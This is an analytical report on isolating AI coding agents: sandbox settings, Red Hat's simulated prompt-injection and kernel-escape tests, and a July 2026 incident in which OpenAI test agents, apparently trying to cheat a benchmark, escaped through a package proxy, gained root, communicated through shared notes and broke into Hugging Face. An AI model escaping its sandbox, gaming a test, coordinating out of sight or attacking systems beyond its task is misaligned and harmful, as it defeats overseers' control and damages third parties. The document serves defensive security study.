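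The choice of runtime also depends on the cloud provider. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* reports that, in late 2026, Google's Kubernetes service offered gVisor and a managed version of Agent Sandbox, and Microsoft's offered Kata. Amazon's had no managed option, so its customers had to install and patch the runtime themselves.

### A hardened configuration, setting by setting

*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the work of a single independent researcher, includes a complete configuration for one sandbox. Apart from the lines that name the object and its type, it has the following settings:

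| Setting | What it does or prevents |
|---|---|
| `namespace: agent-sandboxes` | Puts the sandbox in a section of the cluster whose accounts have no permissions and where privileged pods and host mounts are forbidden |
| `labels` | Lets network and monitoring rules find the sandbox, but prevents nothing alone |
| `runtimeClassName: gvisor` | Stops code from making system calls directly to the host kernel |
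| `automountServiceAccountToken: false` | Keeps the service-account token out of the pod |
| `runAsNonRoot: true` | Prevents the container from starting as root |
| `seccompProfile: RuntimeDefault` | Blocks some dangerous system calls |
| `image: …@sha256:<digest>` | Prevents someone from substituting a different image under the same name |
| `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` | Prevents programs such as `sudo` from gaining extra privileges |
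| `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` | Prevents changes to the programs and libraries in the image |
| `capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}` | Removes special powers, such as changing network settings |
| Limits of one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of disk | Stops a runaway or malicious test from starving other pods |
| A temporary directory at `/workspace`, up to 512 MiB | Gives the agent a place to write, which Kubernetes deletes with the pod |

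The runtime class is the most important setting for protecting against kernel flaws. The settings for root, capabilities and system calls add less protection while gVisor is working, but they become important if someone changes the runtime back to runc.

The token setting is easy to overlook because Agent Sandbox turns tokens off for sandboxes made from a template. This configuration creates a Sandbox directly, so without the setting, the pod would get a token by default. Even with the setting, someone could still manually mount a token as a projected volume.

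The project offers an admission policy to catch such mistakes, a set of rules that the API server applies before it accepts an object. According to Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)*, the policy rejects projected tokens, host directories, privileged containers, and any sandbox that doesn't use gVisor. It also checks the helper containers that run before or beside the main one, where an attacker might hide a forbidden setting. But it checks only Sandbox objects, so anyone allowed to create ordinary pods could avoid it. The namespace therefore needs restrictions on pods as well.

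Many coding tasks would fail under this configuration. The agent can't install system packages, so the image has to include the compiler and every system library the project needs. Large dependencies would exceed 512 MiB of disk, and many builds need more than 1 GiB of memory. An operator can raise the disk and memory limits without weakening the isolation, but fewer sandboxes will then fit on each node.

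The configuration also sets no expiry time. The paper says a sandbox should last for only one session, but Kubernetes would keep this one running until someone deleted it. The configuration doesn't reserve nodes for agents either, so it doesn't limit what an attacker would find after an escape.

In the paper, sandboxes generally have no internet access, and any exceptions go through a proxy that inspects the traffic. Agent Sandbox's looser default for templates blocks the cluster's internal addresses and the cloud metadata service but allows access to the public internet. This lets agents download packages, but it also lets malicious code upload what it steals.

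### Nobody has reported an attack on the architecture

The paper contains no experiments. It argues that several defenses would stop each of four hypothetical attacks, but it gives no measured success rates or costs and acknowledges that nobody has reported a red-team exercise against the design.

In one of the paper's hypothetical attacks, malicious code looks for a service-account token and then tries to exploit the kernel. The paper says that Tetragon, a monitoring tool, would kill the process when it tried to open the token file. But Tetragon monitors the node's kernel, and the attempt would be handled by the guest kernel in a Kata pod or the user-space kernel under gVisor, so Tetragon would probably not detect it. The other defenses might still hold, since the sandbox has no token to steal, but the paper counts Tetragon as a layer of defense even though it may not work with the isolation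 the paper recommends.

When Agent Sandbox's developers tested their admission policy, the API server accepted one correct configuration and rejected 17 faulty ones. The test doesn't show whether an attacker could escape from a sandbox that passes the policy.

### Red Hat's experiment

In July 2026, Red Hat ran two attacks against three pods on an OpenShift 4.21 cluster. Each pod contained the same coding agent, OpenCode, with the model Gemma4-31b. Only the protection differed:

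- One pod ran in a Kata microVM with no filter on its network traffic.
- Another ran in an ordinary container with OpenShell, a sandbox from the chip company NVIDIA. OpenShell uses Landlock and seccomp, and sends network traffic through a proxy that allows only approved destinations. In this test the only approved destination was the model's server.
- The last pod ran OpenShell inside a Kata microVM.

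To test data theft, the testers simulated a prompt injection. They wrote a code patch and put an instruction in its commit message for the agent to send its environment variables, which can include passwords and keys, to another pod. They assumed such an attack would sometimes succeed, so they ran the command themselves instead of using the model.

The kernel attack used Copy Fail to alter the cached copy of a harmless text file. The testers then started a new, ordinary container from the same image on the same node and checked whether the change appeared in it. They cleared the node's page cache between tests so that one couldn't affect the next.

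| Protection | Sending out environment variables | Changing another container's file |
|---|---|---|
| Kata only | Succeeded | Failed |
| OpenShell only | Blocked by the proxy | Succeeded |
| Both | Blocked by the proxy | Failed |

Kata doesn't filter web requests, and OpenShell's proxy was no help against an attack that used no network and worked through the shared kernel.

The kernel attack on the OpenShell pod crossed between containers, since the altered file was visible in a new container. Red Hat describes the attack as "host compromised", which overstates the evidence because the testers didn't become root on the node or take any of its credentials.

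Red Hat also says that tools like OpenShell can't block the kind of socket Copy Fail uses without breaking encryption software. Docker blocked those sockets in May, and the problems its users reported came from the older `socketcall` system call, not from missing encryption. A stricter OpenShell filter could probably have stopped this attack too. Red Hat's broader argument still holds for flaws that attackers can reach through system calls the filter has to allow.

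It is less clear why Kata stopped the exploit, which didn't change even the pod's own copy of the file in the microVM. Red Hat attributes this to virtio-fs, which gives the guest its files, but doesn't report which kernel the guest ran. If that kernel already had a fix, the exploit would have failed because of the fix instead. In either case, the guest's separate page cache should have protected the other container.

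The two attacks suit the two products closely, and the experiment left out several harder cases. The testers didn't try to break out of the microVM, although Januscape had become public that same month. They also didn't run an unprotected pod for comparison, test gVisor, or combine the two attacks. In the last pod, OpenShell ran inside the microVM with the agent, so an attacker who became root there through another kernel flaw might have been able to turn off the proxy and send out the data. Vercel's firewall avoids this weakness because it runs on the host.

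Red Hat has a commercial interest in the result because it sells OpenShift and its Kata-based sandboxes, and also offers its own version of Agent Sandbox with Kata support (Red Hat, 2026). But it published the configurations and scripts, so others can repeat the tests.

The experiment supports using both kinds of protection, but its network policy is too strict for an agent that builds code, because a proxy that allows only the model's server would block every `pip install`. To build a real project, the agent needs at least one more approved destination, and the operator has to make sure that an attacker can't use that connection as a way out.

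## The package proxy in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Many companies supply packages to their agents through a package proxy on their own network. When pip or Cargo requests a package, the proxy downloads it from the public registry, keeps a copy and passes it on, so the agent never contacts the internet directly. OpenAI used such a proxy for its research sandboxes. In July 2026 its agents got out of the sandboxes through the proxy and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

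### Which boundary failed first

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each run had its own container without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI concludes in its August 2026 technical report that the agents were trying to cheat. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions and went looking for them. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Most public information about events inside OpenAI comes from the company itself, although it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings and had two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, assess the models' behavior.

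The proxy was JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own machines. In May, agents first used a flaw in it to reach the internet. In late June, agents made themselves its administrators, and OpenAI took it offline on July 5. OpenAI rebuilt the proxy, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

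| Date | What failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 and July 8 | OpenAI's package proxy | Internet access |
| July 9 | A test sandbox at OpenAI | Root in the virtual machine that ran the sandbox |
| July 11 | A container at Hugging Face | Root on at least one production node |
| July 19 | The package proxy's own container at OpenAI | Root on the node |

Agents used the proxy to reach the internet on July 8, before any container had failed. On July 9, an agent that already had root in the virtual machine tried to connect directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it got out only through the proxy. A stronger sandbox would have kept this agent out of the virtual machine, but it would not have stopped the agents that used the proxy the day before.

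At Hugging Face, the agents combined user credentials they had found on the public internet with flaws in the company's software. They ran code on 41 machines or containers that process datasets ("workers", in OpenAI's report). One agent became root on a node by using the cluster's permissions to enter a container that was already privileged. OpenAI's account of this step mentions no kernel flaw. Within 13 hours of first running code in a pod, the agents had administrator or host-level access in several clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets.

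The failure on July 19 was an ordinary container escape through a published kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362. OpenAI says the escape played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The container belonged to the package proxy, not to an agent. Moving agents into microVMs is therefore not enough if the services they depend on stay in ordinary containers, because an attacker can go through those services instead.

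The agents also ran code in a sandbox rented by a customer of Modal, the cloud company that uses gVisor, and relayed traffic through it. They did not need to break the sandbox's isolation, because the customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet. Modal's chief technology officer, quoted by Willison (2026), said that the company's isolation was not compromised.

### Why the proxy is exposed

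A package proxy accepts requests from untrusted code and connects to the internet. It has administrator accounts and often holds credentials for the company's private packages. It must also handle the package formats of many programming languages, and one of the flaws the agents found was in Artifactory's code for Ruby packages. A separate kernel doesn't prevent attacks on such flaws, because requests to the proxy are permitted network traffic.

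OpenAI had made its proxy more exposed than necessary. Many sandboxes shared one credential that let them write to the proxy as well as read from it. Agents in separate tests left each other notes there without exploiting any flaw, and later used the proxy to share attack techniques and stolen credentials.

On July 9, agents also replaced a trusted container image in the proxy's cache with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the substitute. If a company's developers and agents share a proxy, an altered package could end up in the company's products.

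### Three ways to supply packages

An operator can keep a live proxy, which fetches packages whenever an agent requests them. Another option is a read-only mirror, which holds packages that a trusted job downloaded in advance and has no internet connection that an agent could use. The operator can also cut off the network once the packages are downloaded, as in the earlier policy for a Rust project. OpenAI's report calls Artifactory a package mirror, but it fetched files from outside on request, so it was a live proxy in the sense used here.

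| | Live proxy | Read-only mirror | Fetch, then build offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new dependency during the task | Available immediately | Available if the mirror has it | Needs another fetch |
| What commonly breaks | Dependencies from Git, prebuilt files from other sites | Dependencies from Git, prebuilt files, very recent versions | Install scripts that download files, tests that use online services |
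| What an attacker gains by taking over the package server | A route to the internet | Control of packages that other builds use | Nothing during the build, which can't reach the server |

**A live proxy** disrupts the fewest projects. Builds still fail when a project downloads a dependency directly from a Git repository, or when an install script downloads a test browser from its maker's site. Approving those sites fixes the build but gives malicious code more places to send data.

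**A read-only mirror** can be a plain file server that accepts only downloads, which leaves much less code to attack. But many projects have a lock file, which records the exact version of every dependency, and installation stops if the mirror lacks one of those versions. Without a lock file, pip may choose an older version that the mirror does have, and a test can then fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. An agent also can't install a new security update until the mirror has it, though the delay gives other people time to notice a malicious release before it reaches the mirror. Container images need a mirror as well. Docker can send its sandboxes' image downloads through a company's own mirror, but this setting doesn't cover Python packages.

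**Fetching first and building offline** gives the strongest protection because most third-party code then runs where it can't send data out. During the fetch, pip sometimes runs a source distribution's build code to determine its dependencies, so this stage should accept only wheels or run in a sandbox with no secrets. JavaScript's npm can skip install scripts during the download, but a package whose script fetches a prebuilt program will then fail in the offline stage. Tests that call a web service or download a dataset also fail offline unless the operator supplies recorded responses or the dataset.

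The agent needs a constant connection to its model, so it has to run outside the offline sandbox and send commands into the sandbox. If it needs another package partway through, it should add the package to the lock file and request a new fetch. A person or a fixed rule should check that request, since the agent may have chosen the package because of a prompt injection.

Strict rules can also lead agents to attempt what the rules are meant to prevent. On May 8, an agent at OpenAI had an ordinary spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach, so it tried to attack the proxy to get them. In ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. An offline build with a missing package is also impossible to finish. The agent should have a way to report the missing package and stop,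 and the operator should not reward it only for passing tests.

The offline build is a good choice for a project with a complete lock file, but a mirror is better when the agent has to choose its own dependencies. After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes, required a microVM for every job there and at first blocked all outgoing connections. Its new design lets high-risk jobs use a cached internet service only when a specific task needs it.

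### How credential injection works

Docker Sandboxes, Vercel's sandbox and some other products keep the keys for private packages and model services outside the sandbox and have a proxy add them to requests. Docker's *Manage credentials* and Lens' *Credential Bindings* describe similar steps:

1. A program in the sandbox sends an encrypted web request. Docker gives it a meaningless placeholder where the key would normally be.
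2. The proxy checks the destination and looks up which key belongs to it.
3. The proxy decrypts the request, using a certificate that the sandbox trusts.
4. The proxy puts the real key in the request's header and forwards the request over a new encrypted connection.

This would have defeated Red Hat's test attack, which sent out a container's environment variables, because the variables would have held only placeholders. Keys still need narrow permissions, because code in the sandbox can use them through the proxy. If a GitHub token allows changes to all of a developer's repositories, a malicious dependency can make those changes without seeing the token.

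A service may also send the key back, for example in an error message that repeats the request. Docker's proxy masks keys in responses for one type of secret, but Docker says the proxy can miss a key that the service has altered or split up.

Credential injection complicates some builds. Programs that accept only their own list of certificates reject the proxy's certificate. Docker's built-in GitHub credential doesn't cover GitHub's npm registry, so developers need to set up another secret to install private packages from it. Git over SSH needs a different method, in which the host keeps the private key and signs requests for the sandbox.

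Docker can also limit a credential to the installation phase. The proxy then stops adding it before the agent starts, unless another credential still needs the same domain. This suits a token used only to download private packages.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

Docker Sandboxes can load a "kit", a package that sets up an agent and lists the services it needs. When a developer approved a third-party kit, Docker recorded which domains could receive each key. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), the proxy did not enforce that record, so a later version of the kit could specify a different destination and the proxy would send the developer's real key there.

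The attack worked only if a developer had already approved the service and then started the altered kit. An attacker who took over a popular kit could meet the second condition by publishing an update. PCQuest reports that Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test key for Anthropic's service. The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI and GitHub. Docker fixed it on November 30, 2026, in version 0.55.0, and the published findings include no confirmed widespread attacks.

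The microVM was not breached, but its isolation was irrelevant to this attack because the key was never in the sandbox. The program that leaked the key ran on the host with Docker's full trust. The theft was also hard to detect afterwards because, according to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), the logs did not show that the proxy had added a key to the request.

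According to Docker's documentation, a kit specifies both which sites the sandbox may contact and which of those sites receive a key. A separate list of permitted sites that a kit can't extend would give the operator a second check if the first fails again.

Despite the flaw, there is still good reason to keep keys outside the sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes two flaws in an AWS tool that installs packages for agents. An attacker could use a malicious package name to run commands in the sandbox and read temporary AWS credentials there. The sandbox's Firecracker isolation held in this case too. The attack worked only if the operator had given the sandbox an AWS role, and the damage depended on that role's permissions. AWS's first fix was incomplete, and AWS now advises customers not to pass package names chosen by a model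 to this tool.

A proxy can also leak secrets into the sandbox. In April, Daytona (2026) found that its proxy was passing along a customer's API credential with incoming requests. Anyone who stole the credential could control the organization's other sandboxes. Daytona changed the proxy to remove the credential less than five hours after receiving the report.

### Bad construction or capable models?

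Dubach, a blogger, attributes the OpenAI incident largely to the system's design, in which "an allowed dependency became an Internet path". Docker's *17,600 Actions* also calls agent security a systems problem, though Docker sells a product to address it.

OpenAI's own report strongly supports this view. The proxy was shared and writable, and it ran on a node with a kernel flaw that was already public. Staff noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym, saw that agents were using the proxy to communicate, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

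The best argument on the other side is that agents got through the rebuilt proxy in less than two days, even though OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the vulnerable routes. They kept finding flaws that JFrog and its customers had missed. They also broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which OpenAI had not built. A sandbox that would have held earlier models can fail against agents this capable, even if its operators make no obvious mistake.

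That explains how the agents got through the proxy, but not why getting through it was enough to reach the internet. If the proxy had been a mirror with no outside connection, the agents would still have needed to defeat another control, however many flaws they found in the mirror. The agents' skill makes a second barrier more necessary, so OpenAI's poor design remains the better explanation for how far they got.

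The agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task also depended on their instructions. In preliminary tests, it fell to less than 1% of its previous level when OpenAI gave them the system prompt and software it uses for Codex, its coding agent. Such instructions can make a non-malicious agent less likely to cause trouble, but they have no effect on a malicious package.
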